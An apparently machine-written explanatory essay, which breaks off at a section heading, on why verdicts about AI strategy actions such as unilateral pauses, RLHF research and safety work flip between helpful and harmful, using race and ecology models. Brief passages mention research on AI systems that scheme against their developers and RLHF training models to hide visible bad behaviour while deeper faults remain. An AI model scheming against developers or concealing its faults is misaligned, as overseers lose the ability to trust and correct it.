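# Why arguments in AI strategy so often reverse: explanations and evidence

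## What it means for a strategy's sign to reverse

AI strategy is the study of which actions by developers, states, funders and campaigners make the arrival of advanced AI go better. It is part of AI governance, which *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, describes as the study and shaping of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people build and use AI systems. People who work on AI strategy often report frustration that an action that looks helpful can look harmful once someone raises a consideration nobody had weighed, and a further consideration may make it look helpful again. Researchers and funders have offered several explanations for these reversals, but they have not settled whether the problem is worse in AI than in other areas of policy.

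Suppose the developer with the strongest AI systems is also the most careful, and it stops training new models until its safety research catches up. The pause could make its own models safer, but if its rivals carry on, one of them will eventually overtake it, and the strongest systems will then belong to a less careful company. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that it gave up this commitment because a lone pause could leave the world less safe, with the least protected developers setting the pace and the careful ones losing their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and on November 30 Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO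 delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

### Signs, effects and responses

The sign of an action is whether its total effect, whatever its size, is good or bad compared with what would have happened without the action. A sign reversal is a change in the judgment of that effect from good to bad, or from bad to good.

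Many discoveries about an action change only the estimated size of its effect. For example, a developer might plan a pause because it seems to cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. If closer study shows that the cut is only half a point, the pause is less valuable, but the developer should still go ahead if the downsides are small. If it instead shows that the pause raises the chance by one point, the sign has reversed, and the developer should do the opposite of what it planned. A consideration that reverses the sign is an example of what Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) calls a crucial consideration, one that reveals the need for a major change of direction and not just a minor adjustment.

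A strategy's sign reverses when the judgement of it changes while the action and the circumstances stay the same. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that ends if no other developer follows. That is a different action from an open-ended pause, so a verdict on one doesn't reverse a verdict on the other. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the policy whose drafting he led at Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky (2026) thinks a lone slowdown would probably be counterproductive as things stand, but he can imagine a future in which it is the best option available. These views are consistent because they concern different circumstances.

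The total effect of an action has two parts. The direct effect is what the action changes while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The response effect is what it changes because others alter their behaviour in reply. A response reverses the sign of the total effect only if it is opposite to the direct effect and larger. For example, a response that cancels half of the benefit makes the action less beneficial but doesn't reverse its sign.

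*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of restraint in AI development, gives a feel for the direct effect of a pause. The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the most advanced systems, Ḟ is the pace at which it grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger from having systems of that capability, and k(F) · Ḟ is the danger from advancing. A pause sets Ḟ to zero, which removes the danger from advancing, but the danger from h(F) continues throughout the pause. Meanwhile, research keeps adding to S. With the numbers chosen for the model, a year of safety research at the same share of effort as during full-speed development adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

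A reduction of nearly two thirds is a large direct effect, but the calculation above leaves out rivals. If a rival keeps to its existing plans and overtakes the paused firm, that is part of the direct effect, because the rival has not responded to the pause. This alone can be enough to reverse the sign. Rivals can also respond to the pause. A rival might speed up because it now has a chance of winning, or hire the people who want to work at the front of the field. It might also slow down because the pressure has eased. So "others will take the lead" covers at least two mechanisms, and an argument that a pause backfires should make clear which of them it relies on.

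Two more quantities recur in these arguments. Timelines are how long it will take to develop AI of a given, very high capability. Polarity is how many projects or states hold the most capable AI, from one (unipolar) to many (multipolar). A pause by the leader may lengthen timelines a little, and it may also raise polarity from one to two or three by letting other projects catch up.

### Argued, modelled and observed reversals

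An argued reversal rests on reasoning alone. Anthropic's change of policy is one, and it shows that a judgement can reverse without a new fact. Karnofsky recalls that when METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, it described the danger of careful developers slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead, and proposed an escape clause to deal with it. Karnofsky later came to think that he and METR had overestimated how clearly tests of AI capabilities would inform the world about the risks, and how much policymakers would want strict rules. Someone who still held the more hopeful view on both points could read the same argument without changing the sign they gave the policy.

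A modelled reversal is one derived from a formal model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. Too much knowledge of each other's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because the states skimp on safety. An action that looks plainly good, such as sharing information about progress, can therefore have a negative sign. Unlike argument alone, a model lets a reader change an assumption and check whether the sign stays the same. The assumptions matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that both lose everything in a disaster, and in that model a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own incentive to avoid disaster.

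An observed reversal rests on measured outcomes. In medicine, for example, doctors may believe that a drug helps, and a controlled trial then shows that it harms. AI strategy has little that comes close. The nearest case among the examples so far is Anthropic's old policy, which was supposed to make the company safer and which Karnofsky watched from the inside. He credits it with real gains, especially in making models resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. He also worries that the focus on a few prominent security measures drew effort away from ordinary security work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports another side effect that Anthropic identifies in its reasoning: since reaching a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly measures or even a pause, the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached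 one.

People with an interest in the outcome observed these side effects. Karnofsky does not claim that the old policy did more harm than good overall, and nobody has measured whether it did. As evidence of a reversal, this example belongs with the argued cases, though it is better informed than most.

Fair comparisons between fields match reversals of the same grade, argued with argued and observed with observed. Argued reversals take little effort to produce, and their number depends partly on how many clever people look for them. Observed reversals require somebody to run the trial or keep the records. A field with much debate and few outcomes will therefore accumulate argued reversals, while a field with many trials will accumulate observed ones, even if actions in both go wrong equally often.

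### The claim to be explained

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the problem bluntly in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, came out in October 2025, three months after it was recorded. Wiblin asked whether someone who picks a well-defined safety project could be reasonably confident of doing good, say 60/40, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky thought even 51/49 was too generous and put the chance at "50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive number.

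Karnofsky's example was research on detecting and preventing AI systems that scheme against their developers, which is about as benign as projects in the field get. People might be so excited by the new technique that they use it in place of another approach that would have worked. The technique might perform well and give everyone a false sense of security. It might also persuade some developers that they can control their systems, which would encourage them to press on. All of these outcomes are plausible, and each would make a successful project harmful. Karnofsky, who has spent years on the question, added that whenever he returns to a particular intervention he has new thoughts about whether it is good or bad, which amounts to repeated argued reversals.

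Wiblin was more hopeful about work whose effects he judged over 20, 30 or 50 years. For research on how models work internally, on alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and on security, he thought the odds were nearer 60/40. He also said most such work will probably make no difference either way. These claims are consistent only if the 60/40 odds apply to the projects that do have an effect. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that a narrower scope makes 60/40 more reasonable, but he thought most people who enter the field hope for something larger. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from the time span they have in mind, and less from their views of any given project.

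If a project would do as much good by helping as damage by harming, its average value is the probability that it helps minus the probability that it harms, multiplied by the stakes. That is 2 percent of the stakes at 51/49 and 20 percent at 60/40. A donor who accepts Karnofsky's figure could still fund AI safety because the stakes are so large, but the advantage of doing so over funding a smaller, surer benefit would shrink. Karnofsky himself still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, but by a smaller margin than many of his colleagues believe.

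Wiblin then objected that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, the chance that this helped would surely be better than 51 percent. Karnofsky agreed. His estimate concerned a single person choosing a project, and a larger sample has less noise. Suppose that each project has a 51 percent chance of helping, that all projects matter equally, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the helpful projects outnumber the harmful ones is then about 58 percent with 101 projects, about 74 percent with 1,001, and about 98 percent with 10,001.

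This argument depends on the projects being independent. If they all rest on one mistaken assumption, they go wrong together, and ten thousand of them do no better than one. People in a small field who read each other's work are likely to share some assumptions, so their projects are presumably only partly independent. Karnofsky also warned that a person who sets out to double the whole field might do so counterproductively.

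These figures are the impressions of two well-placed observers, not counts of projects and their results. One of the observers works for an AI company in which his family has a large financial stake. Karnofsky's estimate is unflattering to his own work, which is slight evidence that he is being candid but not that the estimate is accurate. Odds near one half also do not imply frequent reversals, since someone can be unsure about an action for years without changing their mind. But when the case for an action barely outweighs the case against it, a small new consideration is enough to reverse the conclusion, and Karnofsky expects further considerations to keep pulling the estimates towards one half.

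### Two tests for an explanation

Any proposed explanation has to pass two tests. First, it must identify a mechanism that can reverse an action's sign, not just shrink the action's benefits or add uncertainty. If the best guess is that an action does ten units of good, and unknown side effects could add or subtract three, the action still does good on balance. Second, the mechanism must be stronger in AI than elsewhere. Rivals also respond to each other in trade and in war, and by Karnofsky's own account, even distributing bed nets against malaria would come out close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations. An explanation that passes only the first test may explain why policy is difficult in general, but not why AI strategy should be a special case.

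There are six possible explanations for these reversals. Actions in AI strategy work through long chains of cause and effect. Rival developers and states respond to them. The race between those rivals may be near-zero-sum, meaning that each side gains mostly at another's expense, although some outcomes, such as a catastrophe, hurt every side. One action can change both timelines and polarity, and those changes can have opposing consequences. Feedback that shows whether an earlier judgement was right is scarce. And people disagree about the goal itself, with some considering outcomes over billions of years.

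## Long chains of cause and effect

Most work on AI safety helps only through other people's decisions. For example, a foundation pays for research, the research produces a technique, a developer adopts it, and the developer's next system is less dangerous than it would have been. If one of these steps has the opposite effect, perhaps because the technique makes the developer overconfident, the grant does harm. A longer chain has more steps at which this can happen.

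### How a chain loses its sign

Suppose a chain has n links, and each link independently has the expected sign with probability p. Two links that run the wrong way cancel each other, so the chain keeps its expected sign whenever the number of wrong links is even. Count a link as +1 if it runs as expected and −1 if it doesn't. The average value of one link is then 2p − 1, the average value of the product of n links is (2p − 1)^n, and the probability that the whole chain has the expected sign is

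P = (1 + (2p − 1)^n) / 2

With p = 0.9, the probability that the chain has the expected sign is 0.90 for one link, 0.66 for five and 0.55 for ten. Someone who is 90 percent sure of every step in a ten-step argument should be only 55 percent sure of its conclusion, and about 20 of those 55 percentage points come from cases where errors cancel. The result is sensitive to p, and at 0.99 per link a ten-link chain still has the expected sign 91 percent of the time.

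If each link is more likely than not to run the expected way (p > 0.5), the verdict is also more likely than not to be right (P > 0.5), however long the chain. Adding links weakens the case for an action but gives no reason to do the opposite. The verdict reverses when someone checks the links and finds one that runs the wrong way. In a ten-link chain with p = 0.9, one link on average runs the wrong way, so someone who checks all ten and revises the verdict after each discovery will reverse it once on average. These reversals are frustrating, but they make the verdict more likely to be right.

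The formula leaves out the strength of the links, and most influences weaken as they pass along a chain. Suppose an action has 100 units of influence, and a direct path delivers 20 of them to the outcome that matters. A side chain of five links, each passing on half of what it receives, delivers about 3. Even if that chain works against the direct effect, the action still does about 17 units of good. Seven such chains could outweigh the direct effect if they all opposed it. If their signs are random, though, they mostly offset one another, and it would take about forty for their typical combined size to reach 20.

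A reversal therefore needs a side chain that ends in something lasting, such as a permanent monopoly over advanced AI or a dangerous system that anyone can copy. If that outcome matters ten times as much as the one the action was meant to improve, the roughly 3 units at the end of the side chain count as about 31, which is more than the 20 from the direct effect.

Karnofsky gives an extreme example in remarks collected in *Quotes*, a 2025 compilation of ways in which AI safety work might backfire. He has heard many stories of people who did great safety work but annoyed one particular person, and he says this might be why humanity goes extinct. Because the chain ends in extinction, its effects don't fade in the usual way. But the quarrel might instead have prevented the annoyed person from making a bad decision. Without a reason to expect one result over the other, the possibility adds uncertainty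 but doesn't change the best guess.

*Quotes* is more pessimistic, doubting that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call a safety project good or bad on balance without being arbitrary. This doubt would be justified if the side effects were typically as large as the direct effect. But fading is a reason to think that most of them are much smaller, so the doubt applies mainly to projects that could plausibly lead to something permanent.

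### Several paths at once

An action usually affects an outcome in several ways, some of which may increase it while others decrease it. Ecologists have studied this problem for decades because it makes food webs hard to manage. In their terms, a press perturbation is a change that somebody makes and then maintains, such as adding fish to a lake and keeping them there. In 1988 Peter Yodzis found that it is highly uncertain whether such a change will increase or decrease a species' numbers in the long run. According to *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* (Attayde and Hansson, 2001), he argued that ecologists should not assume even that adding predators will reduce the number of prey.

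The mathematics is short. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, write the eventual change in each population as

I = −J⁻¹K

where K lists the direct effects of the change on each species and J lists the direct effects that the species have on one another's growth. Inverting J adds up all the routes by which a change in one species reaches another. The formula holds for small changes to a stable system.

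Their simplest case has one predator and one prey, and a second predator arrives that eats the same prey. The eventual change in the prey is

I(prey) = α · (μ − ψ) · K(prey) / det J

Here α is the turnover rate of the resident predators, det J is positive because the system is stable, and K(prey) is negative because the newcomer eats prey. μ measures how steeply the resident predators' deaths rise with their numbers, and ψ measures how steeply their total catch rises. If μ is larger, the prey decline, as expected. If the two are equal, the residents decline until the prey return to their old level. If ψ is larger, the residents hunt better in larger groups, so once the newcomer has reduced their numbers, the survivors need more prey to keep their population steady. The prey then end up more numerous than before, even though the newcomer's direct effect on them is harmful.

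The signs of the links are sometimes enough to determine the sign of the total effect. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, show that they are enough in a stable network if every loop of influence between species contains an even number of negative links. A predator and its prey break this condition, since prey feed predators and predators reduce prey. AI strategy has many such loops. For example, accidents lead to regulation, and regulation reduces accidents. In a network with a loop like this, the sign of the total effect may depend on how strong the links are.

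*Predicting community responses to perturbations* (Novak, Wootton and colleagues, 2011) tested predictions in real and simulated networks. With as few as about 25 pairwise interactions, predictions were unreliable unless the strengths of the interactions were estimated very accurately. Even poor estimates of strength, however, predicted better on average than knowing only the sign of each interaction, meaning whether its effect was positive or negative. Many arguments in AI strategy give only signs, such as that one thing raises another, which lowers a third. Adding rough guesses at the sizes of these effects should help, even if the guesses are badly off.

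Experiments support some of this. Attayde and Hansson put three small perch into each of four enclosures in a lake, left four others without added fish, and measured the plankton after 14 and 28 days. They treated the direction of an effect as settled only if the effect had at least a 90 percent probability of being positive or at least a 90 percent probability of being negative. Most effects did not meet this threshold, including the largest average gain and the largest average loss at 14 days. Some of this uncertainty is surely noise, since there were only four enclosures of each kind. Directions became more predictable when the researchers grouped species into broad categories and when the experiment ran longer.

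Aufderheide and colleagues tried their method on Gatun Lake in Panama, where people had introduced a predatory fish, the peacock bass. Using rough scaling rules instead of field measurements, the model correctly predicted the direction of change for nine of twelve species or groups. In two of the three errors, the model predicted surprising gains, but both populations declined. One was the black tern, which the model predicted would benefit when its competitors declined. The third error was a group that grew when the model predicted it would shrink. So indirect effects reversed the obvious direction of change in one case, and the model gave them too much weight in two others.

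A version of the fading objection applies here. In *Complexity increases predictability in allometrically constrained food webs*, Iles and Novak (2017) studied food webs whose links follow general rules of body size. They found that larger networks have many weak links and a few strong ones. There are more indirect paths, but they have less influence, and the signs of the responses stay fairly predictable. Whether complexity makes a system hard to predict therefore depends on how strength is distributed across its links. Nobody has measured this for AI strategy, although a few links, such as the decision to release a system, seem much stronger than the rest.

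### Solving the problems that leaders can see

One chain of cause and effect in AI safety depends on the decision whether to release a system. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025), a computer scientist and long-time writer on AI risk, divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can recognise them. Dai calls a problem legible if leaders understand it well enough that they would probably hold back a system while the problem remained unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is so obscure, or so hard to think about, that they would probably release the system anyway.

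Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so leaders release powerful AI sooner. That leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which then cause harm once the system is in use. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that the best use of effort is to make illegible problems legible.

The argument also removes most of the work's direct benefit. If leaders would wait for a solution, somebody will find one before release, whether or not any particular researcher helps. Let g be the probability that leaders would wait, b the benefit of solving the problem if they would not, and c the harm from the lost time if they would. The expected value of the work is (1 − g)b − gc, which is negative when g is greater than b/(b + c). That threshold is 0.5 if b and c are equal, and 0.8 if b is four times c.

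Much of the debate under Dai's post concerned g. One commenter called the idea that leaders would stop "the halt assumption" and doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected that companies under competitive pressure would release a system even after a clear demonstration that it carried a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still holds if it covers only problems that are likely to hold up a release. That is correct, but it narrows the conclusion considerably, because a great deal of safety research deals with other problems. Dai's own examples of problems that would hold up a release are models that express a desire for human extinction or help terrorists on request, and, at xAI, models that are too "woke".

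Later events give mixed evidence about g. Anthropic's decision to put off pre-training its next model shows that concerns its leaders recognise can delay a system, at least at the training stage. Its earlier decision to drop a commitment because of what less careful rivals might do suggests that g falls when competitors are close. Karnofsky's admission that he had overestimated policymakers' appetite for strict rules also lowers g on the government side.

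Earlier release is more clearly linked to less time. A company that holds back a finished system can study it, and researchers can learn more from it than from weaker predecessors. The months lost to an early release would therefore be unusually valuable, which strengthens Dai's case where leaders do wait.

Some researchers expect illegible problems to become obvious by themselves as AI improves, which would make the lost time matter less. One commenter described this view and gave the release of ChatGPT and reports of psychosis linked to chatbots as examples of problems becoming easier to see. Dai is less hopeful, and in a follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, admits to some hopelessness about making all the problems listed there clear to the people who matter. The list includes the concentration of resources and power after human-level AI arrives, and AI systems that are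 bad at philosophy.

Another reply disputes the first step in the chain. Some obscure problems may be solvable only by people who have already worked on the obvious ones. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, and answers that there may be even less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on. To act on that answer, people would need to know which problems those are and have some way to make progress on them. Several commenters asked for examples.

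The argument also implies a reversal over time. Work on an illegible problem is good until somebody makes the problem legible, after which further work hastens release while other illegible problems remain. One commenter objected that legibility comes by degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to make people understand it. This seems right, and it would mean that the work loses value gradually instead of suddenly becoming harmful. Another reader reported that the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about guarding against AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear threats. This reader valued the work less but did not turn against it, and the argument probably supports the same kind of change for most projects, given how uncertain g is.

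### Did work on human feedback speed up AI?

Dai's post mentions an older dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed the method for language models, and it later helped turn those models into popular products. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his part in this work between 2017 and 2020. Before then, he writes, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems that would follow. RLHF was a way to overcome that doubt. More ambitious methods use the same components, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

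The critics argued that work on RLHF did harm by making chatbots good enough to sell, which drew investment that brought dangerous AI closer. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano thought RLHF itself had contributed little to ChatGPT's success. He had seen comparisons between a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human-approved examples and a later version tuned with RLHF, and the gains were real but modest. He thought ChatGPT impressed the public because it was a free, easy-to-use chat interface, and because few people had noticed how good the underlying models had become. Another commenter had tested the older version on dialogue and found ChatGPT clearly better. But the two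 versions may also have differed in their original training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

Within weeks, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and the chatbot became notorious under the name Sydney for its hostile replies. The critic took this as a sign that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not commercially viable, but it was an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Another commenter pointed to Character.AI, whose chatbots impressed users and seemed to rely mostly on prompting and on training with role-play dialogue, though that was also uncertain. RLHF has since become a standard step in training chatbots, which suggests that it is useful but doesn't show how much it contributed to ChatGPT in 2022.

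The critic and Christiano also disagreed about whether someone else would have built RLHF anyway. The critic noted that the only other leading laboratory to set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that others became more and more certain to do so as models improved. Another commenter argued that Christiano's contribution was neutral if others would have done the work anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right. If others would have built RLHF a year later, his team brought forward both the commercial gains and the safety lessons by a year. A smaller head start shrinks both the harm and the benefit, and needn't change which is larger.

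The dispute about investment narrowed once the two sides compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of AI investment, and said he could probably accept the critic's figure. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring forward human-level AI by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release, and guessed a few days for his own work at OpenAI up to 2020. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as effective at speeding up advanced AI as the average dollar in the sector, which would turn one to two weeks into roughly three to ten. The critic also raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS estimated that it had reached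 100 million monthly users in two months.

People even disagree about whether the last link in the chain helps or harms. Christiano argues that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would later have been more abrupt. He thinks most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, and he prefers a world where the decisive training runs cost $10 billion to one where they cost $1 billion. On this view, it might even help if the public noticed AI's progress early. One commenter answered that stronger AI is also useful to reckless people, and that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush. ChatGPT did make the risks of AI more familiar, but nobody has shown that a slower start would have produced a worse rush later.

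The critics also argue that RLHF can do harm apart from its effect on investment, by teaching a model to avoid visibly bad behaviour while leaving deeper faults in place. One commenter on Dai's post treats this as the central example of progress on legible problems making illegible ones worse. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, that companies would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder fixes, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic failures to study.

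Christiano estimates the harm in days or weeks of acceleration but puts no number on the benefits, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. A few days of acceleration is a small harm if RLHF was a real step towards controlling stronger systems. But he says that if the whole approach of training AI on human judgements is impractical, this would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF, since most of the benefits would disappear. For someone who believes the approach is impractical, even a few days of acceleration makes the work harmful on balance.

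### How much chain length explains

Chain length alone does not produce reversals. It pulls confidence towards one half and weakens the effect, but neither would make a good action look bad. The two AI cases have only a handful of links each, and neither verdict depends on many small doubts adding up. Dai's verdict depends mainly on whether leaders would wait for a solution, and the verdict on RLHF depends mostly on whether the method is a step towards safe AI at all. A reversal is possible in both cases because the direct benefit may be close to zero, while the side path ends in the arrival of very powerful AI, which may be impossible to undo.

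Long chains do only slightly better as an explanation that applies more to AI than to other fields. Even with perch and plankton, it can be unclear whether an effect is positive or negative, and economic policy also works through long chains of other people's decisions. AI strategy differs in having fewer direct benefits. A bed net protects the person sleeping under it whatever its other effects, whereas research on controlling future AI systems does most of its good only if those systems arrive and their developers use the research. Many chains also pass through the same few decisions to train or release a system, so an error about those decisions affects the judgement of many projects at once.

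One response is to prefer actions with simpler effects. In the comments under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai argues for stopping AI development until people have worked through the major considerations, since this changes the world least and so is easiest to predict. A halt would avoid much of the uncertainty about what new systems will do, but its effects would still depend on whether every developer able to build them stopped.

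## How rival developers and states respond

A single developer can halt only its own work. Its rivals might then speed up, slow down or carry on as before, and the halt could make the world safer or more dangerous depending on which they do.

### When a response reverses the sign

Suppose that each unit of a lab's speed adds an amount a to the danger, and that the lab gives up one unit. If nobody else changes course, the danger falls by a. Now suppose that rivals make up a fraction r of the lost speed, and that each unit of their speed is c times as risky as a unit of the lab's own. The change in danger is the direct effect plus the response effect:

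ΔD = −a + a·r·c = −a(1 − rc)

Restraint backfires only when rc is greater than 1. If r = 0.6 and c = 1, the lab's restraint keeps 40 percent of its direct benefit. If c is 2 instead, rc is 1.2, and the danger rises by 20 percent of the reduction the lab hoped for.

If rivals are no riskier than the lab that slows down, its restraint backfires only if they more than replace the speed it gave up. An argument that restraint backfires therefore usually needs a claim about how careless the rivals are, as well as one about how eagerly they respond. A few careless rivals can be enough. If a lab of equal care makes up 40 percent of the lost speed, and a lab three times as risky makes up another 25 percent, together they add 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.15 times the risk that the restraint removed. The restraint backfires even though rivals replace only 65 percent of the lost speed.

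Small changes of opinion can reverse the conclusion about whether restraint helps. Someone who is sure that r is 0.6 and thinks c is equally likely to be 1 or 2 should expect restraint to keep a tenth of its direct benefit. If new evidence raises the probability that c is 2 from 50 to 70 percent, the expected value of rc rises from 0.90 to 1.02, and the expected net benefit of restraint becomes negative. Nobody has good estimates of r or c for AI developers, so shifts of this size can easily happen.

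The formula assumes that the danger from each lab adds up. If the danger instead depends only on the world's most advanced system, a trailing lab that slows down has no direct effect on the danger and can only hope to influence the leader. A leader that slows down reduces the danger until somebody overtakes it.

Economists call actions strategic substitutes if one side does less when the other does more, and strategic complements if both move in the same direction. Countries' oil production decisions are often substitutes, because when one country cuts its output, the price rises and others pump more. Price cuts by neighbouring shops are usually complements. Speed in AI development could be either. If rivals speed up when a lab slows down, r is positive. If they slow down too, r is negative, and the lab's restraint does more good than its direct effect alone.

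### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

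If no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en.

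If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To win instead, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the runner-up prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

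More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 1/3 if each team knows only its own, and 5/12 if both know both. A team that knows nothing has to weigh the extra danger of cutting precautions against an even chance of winning without doing so. A team that knows it is weak would probably lose, so it has little to lose by taking risks. A leader that can see a close runner-up has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and in this example the lead is too small for full safety three times out of four. Openness is safer than private knowledge in some cases, when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot, but complete ignorance is always safest.

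Openness can therefore do net harm in this model, but extra caution by one team does not. Suppose two equally careful teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, and one decides to take more care. The other is now more likely to win without cutting corners, so it can be more careful too. Precautions are strategic complements here, so the second team's response adds to the direct benefit of the first team's caution.

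Enmity makes teams cut corners, so measures that reduce it more reliably lower the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. Losing to a rival is then less bad, which affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity. If the teams pledge half the prize and value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.5. In the example with two fully informed teams, the probability of disaster falls from about 42 to about 23 percent. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no team gives anything up alone. But it depends on the winner keeping its word after becoming extremely powerful.

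### When safer technology makes rivals bolder

A safer technology can also provoke a harmful response. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or, once it has reached level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

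In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and a state that uses the weaker version causes a disaster 5 percent of the time. The states' behaviour depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is:

| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do before either has mastered the technology |
|---|---|
| Above about 20 percent | Neither uses it; if they are level, they use the weaker version |
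| About 17 to 20 percent | They use it only if they are level |
| Below about 17 percent | Both use it, whether ahead, behind or level |

If researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent, both states switch to it, and the risk from each attempt rises from 5 to 16 percent. Further safety improvements do reduce the total risk, because the states have no riskier version to switch to.

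Safety progress therefore fails to lower the total risk when fear of an accident keeps rivals from using the riskiest version, and the improvement is large enough to end their restraint but too small to offset the added risk. Wei Dai's argument that solving well-understood safety problems hastens the release of AI has the same structure. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough to use.

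The response is weaker between bitter enemies, because they are already more willing to use the riskiest version, so making it safer is more likely to help. Between moderate rivals, safety research has to achieve more before it does any good. The paper suggests that it may sometimes be better to share safety work only after it has substantially reduced the danger, or to make a weaker version safer so that states choose that one. It doesn't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret.

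In another of the draft's examples, a state that uses a technology of a given power causes a disaster 11 percent of the time if it understands nothing more advanced, and 1 percent of the time if it does. This makes c in the formula 11, so a leader's restraint backfires if the laggard offsets more than about 9 percent of it. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why a leader might rush to finish before a reckless rival does.

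Narrowing the gap between a leader and a laggard could lower or raise the risk of disaster. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. If enmity is low or the technology works poorly, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, supports the idea that laggards take more risks. Enmity was the only factor Stafford and colleagues found whose effect never changed direction. Greater enmity either increases the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

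### Stopping when a rival might not

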